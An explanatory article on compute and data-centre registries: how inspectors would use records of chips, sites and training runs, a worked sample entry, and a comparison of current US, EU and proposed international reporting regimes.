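# Compute and data-centre registries: how inspectors use them to choose sites, and what happens when declarations are out of date

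## What is a compute registry, and what does an inspector need from it?

A compute registry is an official record of AI chips, data centres or large training runs, kept by a government or an international body. ("Compute" means computing power.) Most of its contents come from declarations, which owners, operators and states file about their own hardware and how they use it. Inspectors may be government officials, international officials or accredited auditors. They use the registry to choose which site to visit, then compare the site's entry with the machines they find there. No government appears to run a complete registry, though some laws already require companies to report part of this information.

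### Chips, data centres and training runs

An AI chip is a processor that does the arithmetic of AI models efficiently. According to *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025), a chip sits with its memory on a circuit board, several boards go into a closed server, servers stand in racks, connected racks make up a cluster, and an AI data centre is a facility that houses clusters and their supporting equipment. Chips differ a good deal in speed, so analysts convert chip counts into H100-equivalents, using Nvidia's H100 as the common yardstick. Epoch AI's *Methodology* divides a site's peak rate of 8-bit operations by 1.979 × 10¹⁵ per second, the peak of one H100. Epoch AI is a research organisation that maps AI data centres from satellite images, permits and company statements, and its records are the closest thing to a public registry of sites.

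A training run is the long computation that produces a model. The chips process a large body of data and gradually adjust the model's internal numbers, called weights. The size of a run is its total FLOP, where one FLOP is one arithmetic operation on decimal numbers. xAI's Grok 4 took about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP on roughly 100,000 H100-equivalents, according to Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI data centers*. At the H100's peak 8-bit rate, that would take 29 days without interruption. The actual run must have taken longer, because no real run keeps its chips at their peak rate throughout.

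Thousands of chips in one place need a lot of electricity. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) calculates the power needed for a cluster of 20,000 H100s that Amazon's cloud business had announced. With eight chips to a server and 10.2 kilowatts per server, the cluster would draw more than 25 megawatts before networking, storage and cooling. Sites have since grown much larger. In Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026), the top entry for November is Amazon's New Carlisle site, which Anthropic uses, at about 1,037 megawatts, compared with an average of about 800 megawatts for the city of San Diego.

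Nearly all of that power turns into heat. A rack of 72 recent Nvidia chips draws over 100 kilowatts, about ten times as much as an ordinary data-centre rack, and the equipment that removes the heat has to stand outdoors. Rows of large fans, a line of backup generators and an electrical substation usually make an AI data centre identifiable in satellite images. But Epoch AI notes that Amazon's standard buildings have no obvious cooling fans outside and can still house tens of thousands of the company's own Trainium chips. Sastry and colleagues say an operator could also hide a site underground or inside another industrial facility, though they knew of no AI supercomputer hidden that way.

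The larger difficulty is that these traces reveal little about the work inside the building. Shavit (2023) points out in *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* that training a model for social benefit takes the same hardware as training one for criminal misuse, and that the two differ at most in the code and the data. A satellite analyst can find most of the big sites, but needs another source to learn who rents the chips and what they use them for.

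### Three lists and the links between them

The idea of an official list of AI chips goes back to work from 2023 and 2024. Shavit, then at Harvard, wanted a way for governments to verify each other's compliance with rules on large training runs. In his design, chips would occasionally save a fingerprint of the model held in their memory, developers would keep records of how they trained each model, and inspectors would examine a random sample of chips. Inspectors need a list to draw that sample from, so the design includes a "chip owner directory". The directory records each chip's unique number and first owner, and someone has to update it whenever an owner resells a chip or a chip breaks. The inspections would also check the directory's accuracy.

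Sastry and colleagues proposed an international AI chip registry in February 2024. Chip producers, sellers and resellers would report every transfer to a ledger, and each chip might carry a physical identifier from the factory. They offered the registry as one option among several, said they disagreed among themselves about which were desirable, and asked how a corrupt or oppressive government might misuse such a record. Both proposals rely on the fact that very few factories can make these chips, so counting can start at the factory. This doesn't work for chips already sold, and Shavit conceded that hundreds of thousands were already in use and that governments might be unable even to locate some of them.

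A registry can also list sites, with one entry for each building or campus. Epoch AI's unofficial database covers 96 sites. Where it can, it gives each site's address and power capacity, the type and number of chips, who owns the chips, and which companies use them.

A registry can also list training runs and other workloads (a workload is any program that runs on a cluster). *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) describes two levels of detail. In a low-detail registry, the operator records whether each workload is training or inference (running a finished model), which model and project it belongs to, and how large it is. An operator could probably fake such a record, because nobody re-runs the work to check it. A more detailed registry holds training transcripts, which contain copies of the model saved during training and everything else needed to repeat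 the run, including the data, settings and random seed.

An inspector needs more than one of these lists. A list of chips and their owners may lead only to a leasing company's head office, since owners often keep their chips in someone else's building. A list of sites shows where the halls are but not whose jobs are running in them, and a list of runs without locations doesn't show the inspector where to go. At the Stargate site in Abilene, Texas, Crusoe is developing the campus, Oracle owns the chips and OpenAI uses them. Epoch AI lists three separate users for Colossus 2, which belongs to SpaceXAI. Such arrangements are normal because most AI development happens on rented chips that the developer uses remotely. Sastry and colleagues therefore think that a regulator can learn only a limited amount from the location and ownership of chips.

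The records therefore have to be linked, so that an inspector can start from any one and find the others. A chip's record needs its site's ID number, and a run's record needs the ID numbers of the site and chips it uses. The tenant, or user, is the hardest link to identify from outside. Epoch AI can name a chip owner for 90 percent of the sites it covers but a user for only 74 percent. The deals behind the missing names are often secret, so only a declaration is likely to supply them.

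### A sample entry

Here is how one joined-up entry might look. The site, the companies and all the figures are invented.

| Field | Entry | What the inspector wants to know |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Site number | 0417 | Which chip and run records belong here? |
| Address | Hall 2, 14 Quarry Road, Marsh End | Where do I go, and to which hall? |
| Operator | Brackwater Hosting | Who lets me in and answers for the declaration? |
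| Chip owner | Tern Leasing | Who has to account for a missing chip? |
| Tenant | Pinder Labs, whole hall, since 1 February 2026 | Who can explain what the chips are doing? |
| Chips | 16,000 Nvidia H100s in 2,000 servers | What should I count? |
| Serial numbers | List of 16,000 attached | Are these the declared chips, or others like them? |
| Power for computing equipment | 23 megawatts | Does the electricity fit the count? |
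| Workload | One training run of 5 × 10²⁵ FLOP, 2 March to 1 May 2026 | What should be running today? |
| True as of | 31 March 2026 | How old is this information? |
| Filed | 14 April 2026 | Did the operator report on time? |
| Planned changes | 4,000 chips move to site 0522 in early June 2026 | Will the hall look like this when I arrive? |

An inspector can check several of the fields against one another. At 10.2 kilowatts each, 2,000 servers draw 20.4 megawatts, and adding Epoch AI's allowance of 14 percent for other computing equipment gives about 23 megawatts, which matches the declaration. If the meter showed 35, the inspector would have reason to look for servers missing from the entry. The inspector can also check the declared run against the hardware. Sixteen thousand H100s working at their 8-bit peak for sixty days could perform about 1.6 × 10²⁶ operations, so the run used about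 30 percent of the theoretical maximum, which is believable. If Pinder Labs had declared a run a tenth as large, the inspector would want to know how the remaining capacity was used.

Inspectors need serial numbers because a count alone doesn't identify individual chips. The first step in Shavit's inspection is to compare the number on the chip with the number on the list, which shows that this is the chip the inspector asked for and that the owner has not secretly sold it. If the registry gave only a count, an operator with two halls could truck the same servers from one to the other ahead of the inspector and pass both inspections.

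### Accuracy, completeness and timeliness

An entry is accurate if it was true when the operator filed it. Epoch AI describes an error in one of its own estimates. When it counted the cooling units at Microsoft's Fairwater site in Wisconsin, it mistook air-cooled condensers for cooling towers and arrived at 1.5 gigawatts, far too much for a building of that size. The site was on the list and the images were usable, but the figure was wrong from the start. The data behind one of Epoch AI's charts also includes a site called "TEST for cooling quantities", whose figures repeat those of Google's Omaha data centre date by date. This is harmless in a research chart, but an inspectorate that chose sites at random from such a table could send somebody to a place that does not exist.

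Completeness means that everything that should be in the registry is in it. Epoch AI put its own coverage at 46 percent of the world's deployed AI computing capacity on 3 December 2026, with a 90 percent confidence interval from 30 to 79 percent. Even if every entry were correct and current, more than half of that capacity would be missing on the central estimate, much of it perhaps in sites below 100 megawatts, which are harder to find. The wide interval also shows that the keeper of a list can be quite unsure how much it leaves out.

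Timeliness is whether an entry still describes the site on the day someone uses it. Epoch AI's figures for Abilene show about 250,000 H100-equivalents on 24 March 2026 and about 510,000 on 23 May. An inspector who arrived in late May with the March figure would have found about twice the expected capacity, even though nobody had lied or made a mistake. An outdated declaration is one that was true when filed but no longer is. The sample entry above will also become outdated. By mid-June the run at Quarry Road should be over and a quarter of the chips moved out, and the move is mentioned only in the line about planned changes.

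A registry entry may also need more than one date, because its fields go out of date at different speeds. An address lasts for years and a tenant perhaps for months, while a workload can be over in weeks. Epoch AI's chart data name Anthropic as the user of Colossus 1 on every row back to 2024, apparently because the table gives capacity as it was on each date but lists the present tenant throughout. An inspector who wanted to know who was using the site in 2024 could easily go to the wrong company.

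### Informing policy and choosing sites to inspect

How much these failings matter depends on how the registry is used. A ministry that wants to know how much computing power a country has, or how fast the total is growing, can use rough entries. Epoch AI reports that its estimates of a site's power fall within a factor of 1.4 of the true value about 80 percent of the time, and over many sites some of the errors will cancel. With the same margin at a single site, a figure of 16,000 chips at Quarry Road could mean anything from about 11,400 to 22,400, so an inspector who counted 12,000 would have no grounds for saying any were missing.

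To select a site and then test its declaration, an inspector needs an exact address, a quantity that a person can count or meter, and the date on which that quantity was true. Epoch AI has a street address for 82 of its 96 sites, which is enough for a map but leaves 14 sites without the address an inspector needs. Forecasts are useful for policy, but inspectors mostly cannot use them. For example, the Fairwater site in Wisconsin should reach about 2,263 megawatts in 2028, but an inspector who went there in 2026 could not verify that number because the site would still be under construction.

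The figures should also come from separate sources. Where Epoch AI has no company disclosure, it usually estimates the number of chips by dividing a site's power by the power each chip needs. This is a sensible way to estimate the count, but the same power figure can't then be used to check it. For an inspection, the count might come from the operator and the power from the electricity supplier.

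Inspectors can use declarations as a list of sites to monitor or as a list of chips to sample. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a draft treaty, would require its parties to accept continuous on-site verification of chip use at the sites they declare, so the list of sites would determine where inspectors work from day to day. If the available methods could not give enough assurance, the operator would have to switch the chips off, and inspectors or another approved mechanism would confirm that they stayed off. In Shavit's scheme, inspectors instead draw a sample of chips from the directory. The sample's size depends on how large a run they want to catch, and they can never select a chip that is not in the directory.

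Detail of this kind creates a security risk. Sastry and colleagues warn that a regulator's collected reports on computing use would be an unusually attractive target for commercial and state espionage, and a registry fit for inspections would hold more detail than most such reports. A competitor could learn from the Quarry Road entry alone where Pinder Labs is training its next model, how large the run is and when it is due to finish.

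## Which registries and reporting duties exist today?

As of December 2026, no law in force combines chips, sites and training runs in a single record. Several offices each collect part of what the Quarry Road entry contains. The US Commerce Department receives reports on some exported chips, the European Commission keeps a database on data centres' energy use, and a separate EU law requires developers to report their largest models. Different companies file under each rule, and the thresholds use different units (chip performance, electricity, FLOP), so even an official who could see all the filings would struggle to match them.

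### Chips

The duties on chips come mostly from export control. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) decides which goods need a licence to leave the United States, and its rules still apply to the goods once they are abroad. Its newest rule on AI chips, *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), has been in force since 19 November. The bureau wanted to close a gap described in the National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026). A company headquartered in China could not buy the most advanced US chips, but could apparently rent time on the same chips in a data centre in Malaysia or Singapore.

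Under the new rule, a supplier needs a licence to ship advanced chips to a data centre outside the United States if it knows that the centre gives certain companies access to more than 12,000,000 TPP. These are companies that are headquartered, or whose parent company is headquartered, in Macau or in a country under a US arms embargo, such as China, Russia or Iran. TPP (total processing performance) is the US measure of a chip's capacity, and the rule counts the total for all the chips concerned. The National Law Review calculates that 758 H100s, or 95 servers of eight chips each, are enough to pass the threshold. At 10.2 kilowatts per server, they would draw slightly less than one megawatt. Quarry Road's 16,000 H100s total about 253 million TPP, 21 times the threshold.

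The 12,000,000 figure measures only what the restricted companies can use, not the data centre's total capacity. A hall with 100,000 chips and only French banks as customers stays below it. The licence files will therefore describe only the data centres that serve restricted companies and ask for permission, so they will not provide a general list of large sites.

Operators must also count capacity across "linked" data centres, according to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *New US Export Controls Target Overseas Cloud Computing* (2026). Sites are linked if their network connections let them share resources, balance workloads and copy data. The firm says it is unclear from the rule whether an operator must add together the capacity it gives to separate restricted customers. To check such a case, an inspector would need to know how the sites are connected and how much capacity each tenant uses,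 and neither is in the Quarry Road entry.

The rule does require data centres to act on later changes. If a data centre bought its chips lawfully and later starts to serve a restricted company above the threshold, the bureau treats the change as a new transfer, which needs a licence even if no chip has moved. Data centres that already provided a "significant volume" of computing power to such companies have until 17 February 2027 to obtain a licence. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer point out that the rule does not define the phrase, and that applying by that date is not enough.

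Much of the information about tenants will stay in the suppliers' files. A supplier must find out how the data centre screens its customers, including who owns or controls them, and be able to give these details to the bureau. If the data centre refuses or cannot answer, the bureau presumes that the supplier knew of a forbidden use, unless the supplier resolves the doubt before shipping. Suppliers therefore have a strong reason to ask, but an inspectorate could hardly choose sites from records held by dozens of companies, each covering only its own customers.

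One filing does record both the tenant and the quantity of computing power. Data centres may serve restricted companies without a licence if the chips run only "commercial recommender systems", such as those that rank products in an online shop. According to Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026), the supplier must then report the customer, the aggregate TPP and the checks it performed. Inspectors would want similar information about every tenant, but the rule requires it only for a use that the government considers fairly harmless. Katten also warns that the rule's introduction seems to contradict the exemption, because it gives these operators 90 days before they need a licence.

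#### Monthly shipment reports

The rule's regular reports concern Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where the bureau sees a high risk that chips will end up with forbidden users. Advanced chips now need a licence to go to these countries, unless the recipient has its headquarters or ultimate parent in the United States and the exporter reports to the bureau each month. A&O Shearman's *BIS Interim Final Rule* (2026) confirms that the exporter, not the data centre, files the report. It is due by the first business day of the month after the transaction, so the first deadline was 1 December 2026.

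These reports are quick by the standards of this field, but they probably don't lead to a street address. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) describes their content as "detailed product information", which could mean models and quantities but not the hall where the chips will run. An older US duty, on exports of high-performance computers to certain countries, requires more. The eCFR, the online edition of US federal regulations, lists the end user's name, contact person, address and telephone number among the required details. Even that address might be only an office, as Tern Leasing's would be.

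A shipment report also records a movement on one date. To learn what a company holds in Malaysia today, an official would have to add up all its past deliveries and subtract whatever broke, left the country or changed hands. The bureau's rules treat a change of user or use inside a country as a transfer, so a resale may produce a new record. But a company that moves its own servers from one hall to another and uses them as before probably owes no report. The 4,000 chips due to leave Quarry Road in June could be moved this way without the original exporter knowing.

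The National Law Review notes that the rule does not cover chips that stay in the United States, because they have not been exported. It therefore leaves out Abilene, New Carlisle, Colossus 2 and the Fairwater site in Wisconsin. Chip factories have a separate reporting duty under the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025). That duty concerns the customers a factory makes chips for and does not extend to the data centres where the chips are used.

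A court might strike down the rule's duties on data centres that rent out chips. According to WilmerHale, the bureau used to advise that its regulations did not cover providing computing power, since the provider ships nothing to the user. The bureau had also supported a bill, the Remote Access Security Act, that would have given it authority over such services, but Congress has not passed it. The monthly reports look safer because they concern physical shipments, which the bureau has always regulated.

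#### The programme that the rule abolished

The same rule repealed the Data Center Validated End-User programme, the one US scheme that provided for site visits. From October 2024, the programme let approved data centres abroad receive advanced chips without a licence for each shipment. To qualify, an operator had to give the bureau a customer list, a description of its security and any connections to entities on national-security lists, according to Capacity Media's *What is the impact of export control regulations on US data centres?*. Once approved, it had to file periodic reports and accept on-site inspections.

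The approval also covered specific sites. Mondaq's *New Data Center Validated End User Program* explains that an approved company could move chips within a country only to another of its own authorised locations. An inspector with such a file would have had an address, a customer list and a right to enter, which is most of what the first half of the Quarry Road entry provides. But the programme could never have produced a complete list, because it was voluntary and a company that did not want inspections could apply for ordinary licences instead.

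The bureau revised the programme in January 2025 through the AI Diffusion Rule, a worldwide licensing system that it never enforced. Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) lists the programme among the parts the November rule removed. The bureau can still check end users abroad under its general powers, but it no longer has a standing group of data centres that agreed to inspection in return for easier supply.

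#### Malaysia's planned declarations

Malaysia's trade minister, Johari Abdul Ghani, said in November 2026 that a law would make data-centre operators disclose their electricity consumption and the number of GPUs (graphics processing units, the most common kind of AI chip) they import. The duty will apply only to GPUs under US export controls, according to The Straits Times' *Not all data centres need to declare GPUs under new US rule* (2026). The digital ministry expects to bring a data-centre bill to Parliament in 2027, if the government approves it.

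Inspectors could check the chip counts against the electricity figures, but the exemption for Chinese-made GPUs makes this check much less useful. Suppose a hall draws 23 megawatts and its operator declares 8,000 H100s, which would explain about half of the load. The rest could come from undeclared H100s or from Chinese-made GPUs that the operator doesn't have to declare. An inspector would have to visit to find out, and might well find that the site is fully compliant.

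The ministry also lacks details of the operators' customers in China and is still collecting them. Royce Tan, an analyst at MBSB Research, told the newspaper that this was understandable because operators had never had to disclose such information and most are bound by confidentiality agreements. He said colocation companies, which rent out space and power for other firms' servers, may not know who ultimately uses the machines. A law can require these companies to report their end users, but they will first have to get the information from their tenants.

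### Data centres

The European Union has the largest official scheme that lists sites. Its Energy Efficiency Directive of 2023 applies to data centres whose computing equipment has an installed power demand of at least 500 kilowatts, except those that serve only defence or civil protection. Owners and operators report to a European database, in some countries through a national authority. The first reports were due by 15 September 2024, and since 2025 the annual deadline has been 15 May.

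Under the Commission's 2024 regulation on the database, an operator reports the data centre's name, its municipality, and its owner and operator with their contact details. It also reports the installed power of the computing equipment, the floor area, the year's electricity and water consumption, the waste heat reused and the share of renewable energy. The 500-kilowatt threshold covers practically every site that matters for AI, since that much power supports only about 340 H100s. But the operator doesn't report how many AI chips it has, who owns them or which companies rent them, so a bank's record-keeping centre and an AI training hall of the same power could look much alike in the database.

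An inspector could identify the town and the operator from such an entry, but would have to ask for the street and the hall. Few people can see individual entries, because the regulation requires the Commission and the member states to keep them confidential. The public sees only totals for each country and for the Union. The Commission has no inspectors of its own for this purpose, so enforcement falls to the member states.

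The information is also old by the time anyone uses it. A report filed in May 2026 describes calendar year 2025, and the operator need not replace it until May 2027, when its newest figure is more than sixteen months old. This is acceptable for annual energy statistics, but a data centre can grow much faster than its reports are updated, as Abilene did when it doubled its capacity in two months.

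Missing reports are a worse problem. The Commission estimates that only about a third of the data centres above the threshold reported in the first round. That figure is uncertain because the Commission has to estimate how many such data centres exist. Reporting may improve as operators get used to it and national authorities begin to penalise those that don't report. At the first-round rate, though, about two-thirds of these data centres would be missing from the database, and inspectors who chose sites from it could not select them.

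Germany's Energy Efficiency Act of 2023 went further and set up a national register with a threshold of 300 kilowatts. The lower threshold brings in more small server rooms, but these hardly matter for AI training, and the German register is also about energy.

The United States has no comparable federal database. H.R. 9183, a bill in the House of Representatives, would require annual reports from data centres above 50 megawatts. If that figure refers to computing equipment alone, a site could hold about 34,000 H100s before it had to report, and Quarry Road, at less than half the threshold, would be exempt. The giant campuses would all have to report. If the bill has not passed when the current Congress ends in January 2027, it lapses, and its supporters would have to reintroduce it.

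### Developers and training runs

The EU's AI Act puts the reporting duty on developers. It presumes that a general-purpose model poses a "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10²⁵ FLOP. The developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of meeting this condition, or of learning that it will meet it. Notice can therefore be due before training starts, because a company books its chips long before a large run and usually knows the approximate size in advance.

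Pinder Labs' run of 5 × 10²⁵ FLOP began on 2 March and lasted about sixty days. At a steady pace it would have crossed 10²⁵ after twelve days, on 14 March, and the notice would have been due by 28 March at the latest. Since Pinder Labs had planned the full run from the start, the two-week notice period would have begun earlier. Either way, the Commission would have learned of the run while it was still under way, sooner than it would have from an annual report.

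The notice would not have identified a site to inspect, because it has to show that the model meets the condition and so covers the model and the amount of computation. Developers must also keep technical documentation on the training, including the computing resources, training time and energy consumed, which the Commission's AI Office can demand. Neither the notice nor the documentation has to include the address of a data centre. The Act applies to models offered in the EU wherever developers trained them, so the data centre may well be outside the EU, for example in Texas.

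The Commission can request documents and evaluate a model through a technical interface or its source code. An evaluator can learn a lot about the model this way, but nothing about whether the developer has a second training run under way elsewhere. Since August 2026 the Commission has also been able to fine developers. It publishes a list of the models with systemic risk, which it must keep up to date.

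Two US states have also written laws about developers. New York's RAISE Act, which is aimed at companies that have trained a model with more than 10²⁶ FLOP and have annual revenue above $500 million, makes large developers register with an office in the state's Department of Financial Services. Registration began in November 2026, and the law takes effect on 1 January 2027. In Illinois, SB 315 provides for audits from 2028. Both laws can lead an official to a company's head office and its safety documents, but an auditor who works from documents doesn't need a data centre's address. Pinder Labs' run used half of New York's FLOP threshold, so it would not have brought the company under the RAISE Act.

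### The US reporting order of 2023

The United States came closest to linking records of data-centre sites and training runs under President Biden's Executive Order 14110 of October 2023. The order used the Defense Production Act, a Korean War-era law that lets the government demand information from industry. It told the Commerce Department to collect two kinds of report, with the first due within 90 days.

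Developers had to report training runs above 10²⁶ FLOP, or above 10²³ for models trained mainly on biological sequence data. They had to say what they were training or planned to train, who held the weights, how they protected those weights and how the model had performed in safety tests. Anyone who acquired, developed or possessed a large computing cluster had to report its existence, location and total computing power. The order defined such a cluster as machines in one data centre, joined by a network faster than 100 gigabits per second, with a theoretical peak of at least 10²⁰ operations per second. That is about 50,000 H100s at their 8-bit peak. Quarry Road's peak of 3.2 × 10¹⁹ operations per second is below that threshold, so the cluster would not have had to be reported.

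The same department was therefore to receive reports of both cluster locations and training runs. The order did not require developers to say which cluster they used for each run, so officials would have had to ask. It also told the department to propose requiring US cloud companies to report foreign customers who trained large models, which would have supplied some of the missing information about tenants.

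In September 2024 the Bureau of Industry and Security proposed making the reports quarterly. Companies would have told the bureau whether they had carried out a reportable activity or planned one within the next six months, and would then have had 30 days to answer its questions. Such advance notice is rare among the regimes described here. It would have helped an inspector arrive during a run, although the proposal gave nobody a new right to enter a data centre. President Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, before the bureau had finalised the proposal.

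### The regimes compared

The last column gives the best location that an official could expect from the filing alone.

| Regime | What it lists | Threshold | Who files | First deadline | Duty to update | Who sees the data | Power to inspect | Location |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| US remote-access rule: licences | Data centres abroad that serve restricted companies | Over 12,000,000 TPP for those companies | Supplier or data centre | 17 February 2027 for existing services | New licence if the use changes | Bureau of Industry and Security | General end-use checks | Site or recipient, for applicants only |
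| US remote-access rule: monthly reports | Chips shipped to US-headquartered recipients in five countries | Any covered chip or server | Exporter | 1 December 2026 | Monthly, for new transactions | Bureau of Industry and Security | General end-use checks | Perhaps the recipient |
| US Validated End-User programme (repealed 2026) | Approved data centres abroad and their customers | None; voluntary | Data centre | On application, from October 2024 | Periodic reports | Bureau of Industry and Security | Yes, on site | Authorised site |
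| Malaysian declarations (planned) | Imported GPUs and electricity use | GPUs under US export controls | Data-centre operator | None yet | Continuing collection planned | Malaysian government | Not yet settled | Probably the site |
| EU data-centre database | Power, energy, water and floor area | 500 kilowatts | Owner or operator | 15 September 2024 | Annual | Commission and member states; public sees totals | Left to member states | Municipality |
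| EU AI Act | Models with systemic risk | 10²⁵ FLOP | Developer | Two weeks after the condition is met or foreseen | New notice for each new model | Commission; list of models is public | Documents and model access | Developer's office |
| New York RAISE Act | Large developers | 10²⁶ FLOP and 500 million dollars in revenue | Developer | November 2026 | None when chips or runs move | State office | None specific to data centres | Developer's office |
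| US Executive Order 14110 (revoked 2025) | Large clusters and training runs | 10²⁰ operations per second; 10²⁶ FLOP | Cluster's owner; developer | January 2024 | Continuing; quarterly reports proposed | Commerce Department | None | Cluster's location |

Only the repealed US programme both identified sites and included a right to visit them, but it didn't cover training runs. The revoked order covered sites and training runs but not individual chips. Among the laws now in force, the two European ones come closest to complementing each other, because they apply in the same territory and the Commission administers both.

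Suppose Marsh End is in the EU. Brackwater Hosting reports a 23-megawatt data centre to the energy database. Pinder Labs notifies the Commission of its model and keeps a record of the energy used in training. The two filings have no site number in common, and neither mentions Tern Leasing or the serial numbers of its chips. An official who suspected a connection could try to match the filings by electricity use. A 60-day run at 23 megawatts would use about 33 gigawatt-hours, roughly a sixth of the hall's annual use at that load. But the database holds only the annual total, and any other site of similar size could have supplied the same 33 gigawatt-hours.

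## How would a full registry of AI chips be built and kept current?

Full registries are meant to avoid this guesswork by numbering every chip and requiring someone to report where it goes. Some proposals would have governments count existing chips, while others would track each new chip from the factory onward. No government has tried either approach at scale, so the deadlines and thresholds in these proposals are estimates.

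### The draft agreement's registry

The most detailed design is in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, a draft treaty that Aaron Scher and three colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute published in November 2025. They want governments to halt work towards superintelligence, meaning AI substantially smarter than humans at all cognitive tasks. The registry would help enforce that halt, so its rules are much stricter than current laws. The United States and China would lead the agreement, and an international office called the Coalition Technical Body would keep the records.

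The registry would cover any group of AI chips with more computing capacity or more memory than 16 H100s, which have 1,280 gigabytes in total. Chips count as one group if they are in the same place, are connected by fast network links, or work together on the same job. Three ordinary eight-chip servers in one building would exceed this threshold. They would draw about 31 kilowatts, a sixteenth of the power at which the EU's reporting duty begins.

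Scher and colleagues chose 16 chips partly because few individuals own that many, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025, and partly because a prohibited training run on 16 H100s would take about two years. They also worried about enforcement, because they think authorities can probably find clusters of 10,000 chips easily but may have great difficulty finding clusters of fewer than 100.

Operators would report to their national authorities, and each state would then file a register for its whole territory. The first register would be due within 120 days of the agreement taking effect. For every covered cluster, it would have to list the location, type and quantity of the chips, their serial numbers or other identifiers where these exist, and the network connections between them. Training needs much faster links than inference does, so inspectors could use the connection data to judge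 roughly what a cluster can do.

The list of required fields leaves out the chips' owner, the tenant and the power supply, all of which appear in the Quarry Road entry. This matters less than it seems, because people or instruments at declared sites would continuously monitor how the chips are used. Inspectors who visited once a year would need those fields much more. If a state keeps its chips in too many places to monitor, the draft lets the Technical Body tell it to bring them together. The draft also suggests that inspectors should be able to reach any cluster within 12 hours of landing at an international airport.

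After the first filing, each state must send an updated register at least every 90 days. It must also announce any transfer of chips, at home or abroad, at least 14 days ahead, and the chips may not move until the Technical Body approves. Inspectors may watch the move. In an emergency, the state can move the chips first and report as soon as practicable. The 14-day notice rule should apply to the 4,000 chips due to leave Quarry Road in June.

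Broken and surplus chips stay on the register as if they worked until the Technical Body certifies their destruction. Without this rule, an operator could report working chips as broken and move them elsewhere. Inspectors must therefore count stored chips that aren't running as well as those that are, or their total will fall short of the register's.

A state must separately report any training run above 10²² FLOP before it starts, including the code, the training data and an estimate of the run's size. US and Chinese inspectors at the site must both approve the run in writing. The reporting threshold is a thousand times lower than the EU's. The agreement bans new runs above 10²⁴ FLOP altogether, and Pinder Labs' run would be fifty times that limit.

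The Technical Body would coordinate the tracking of new AI chips from fabrication through sale to installation at a declared site. Any factory where this tracking was not possible would have to stop making AI chips.

### Why most chips come before most clusters

Scher and colleagues would have authorities find clusters in stages, starting with the largest because these could complete a prohibited run soonest and are the easiest to find. On day 1, authorities would identify and begin to monitor all clusters above 10,000 H100-equivalents. They would reach those above 1,000 by day 10 and those above 100 by day 100. The smallest covered clusters, between 16 and 100, would take until the second year. The plan assumes that states were already tracking clusters above 1,000 before the agreement took effect, and without that preparation the day 1 deadline would hardly be realistic.

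The proposal assumes that cluster sizes follow a Pareto distribution, in which a few very large clusters can make up most of the total, and fits this distribution to data on existing AI supercomputers. Its example is an invented country with 750,000 H100-equivalents in 1,250 clusters.

| Stage | Clusters added | Chips in each | Clusters registered so far | Chips registered so far |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
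| Day 1 | 10 | 50,000 | 0.8% | 67% |
| Day 10 | 40 | 4,000 | 4% | 88% |
| Day 100 | 200 | 300 | 20% | 96% |
| Year 2 | 1,000 | 30 | 100% | 100% |

On day 100 this country's registry would list 96 percent of the chips but only a fifth of the clusters. Whether that is good enough depends on what the missing clusters could do. One cluster of 30 chips is little use for a large run, but the thousand missing clusters together have 30,000 chips, nearly twice as many as Quarry Road.

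In *Verification for International AI Governance*, Harack, Trager and colleagues plan for a future in which developers can spread one training run over many data centres with little loss of efficiency. Governments would then have to cover small sites too. The draft agreement partly allows for this, since it treats chips that work together as a single cluster even if they are far apart, and it restricts research on distributed training. But inspectors can apply the counting rule only to chips that somebody has reported or found.

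The schedule also seems inconsistent with the agreement's text. It allows states until year two to register the smallest covered clusters, but the text gives them 120 days to register every covered cluster. One way to reconcile the two is to treat the first register as a list of what owners have reported. Scher and colleagues expect owners to have reported all covered clusters by day 100, and authorities could spend the remaining time looking for any that owners had concealed. The register would then appear complete about a year and a half before anyone had good reason to believe it was.

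A staged schedule also gives states more opportunity to hide chips, as its proposers acknowledge. On day 1, officials would go to the major data centres to stop anyone from removing chips, while aircraft monitored for suspicious activity. But the owner of a 90-chip cluster would have months to move it before anyone came.

### Registries that start at the factory

Shavit's chip-owner directory depends on a chain of custody, a record of who is responsible for a chip at each step. The chain begins at the factories that can make advanced chips, which numbered fewer than two dozen in 2023. An international consortium of governments would monitor these factories, perhaps with continuous video of the key machines, to count the chips each one produces.

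The factories send the chips as uncut wafers to other plants for cutting and packaging. These plants are less concentrated, so each shipment has to be secure and traceable. If anything goes missing, the most recent holder is responsible. Once a chip reaches its final owner, usually a data-centre operator, the directory relies largely on the owner to report changes. If an owner claims to have lost a large number of chips, the consortium can investigate.

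Under Shavit's scheme, inspectors could work without an address for each chip. They ask the owner for a chip by its serial number, and the owner either lets them into the data centre or sends the chip to a neutral inspection site. Sending the chip suits owners who do not want foreign inspectors in their data centres, but it is much less useful to inspectors who want to see what else is in the building.

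Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, proposes building a similar registry from today's export controls. Belfield, who co-authored Sastry's 2024 proposal for an international chip registry, reuses its rule for reporting transfers. The United States and its allies would give each state-of-the-art chip a unique identifier and track it from fabrication to destruction. Auditors would later check the records at random, with visits to sites from chip factories to data centres.

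Belfield calls the whole scheme a Secure Chips Agreement. It would eventually bar exports of these chips to countries that do not meet international safeguards. Countries would have a strong reason to join, because their companies would soon fall behind competitors if they could not buy new chips.

Belfield thinks the registry could start, at a minimum, with reports from six companies: Nvidia, the chip manufacturer TSMC, Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta. This would be cheap to run, but it leaves out some important owners, such as Oracle and SpaceXAI. Nvidia's reports would cover its own sales to such companies, but if Oracle resold some of its chips, none of the six would necessarily know.

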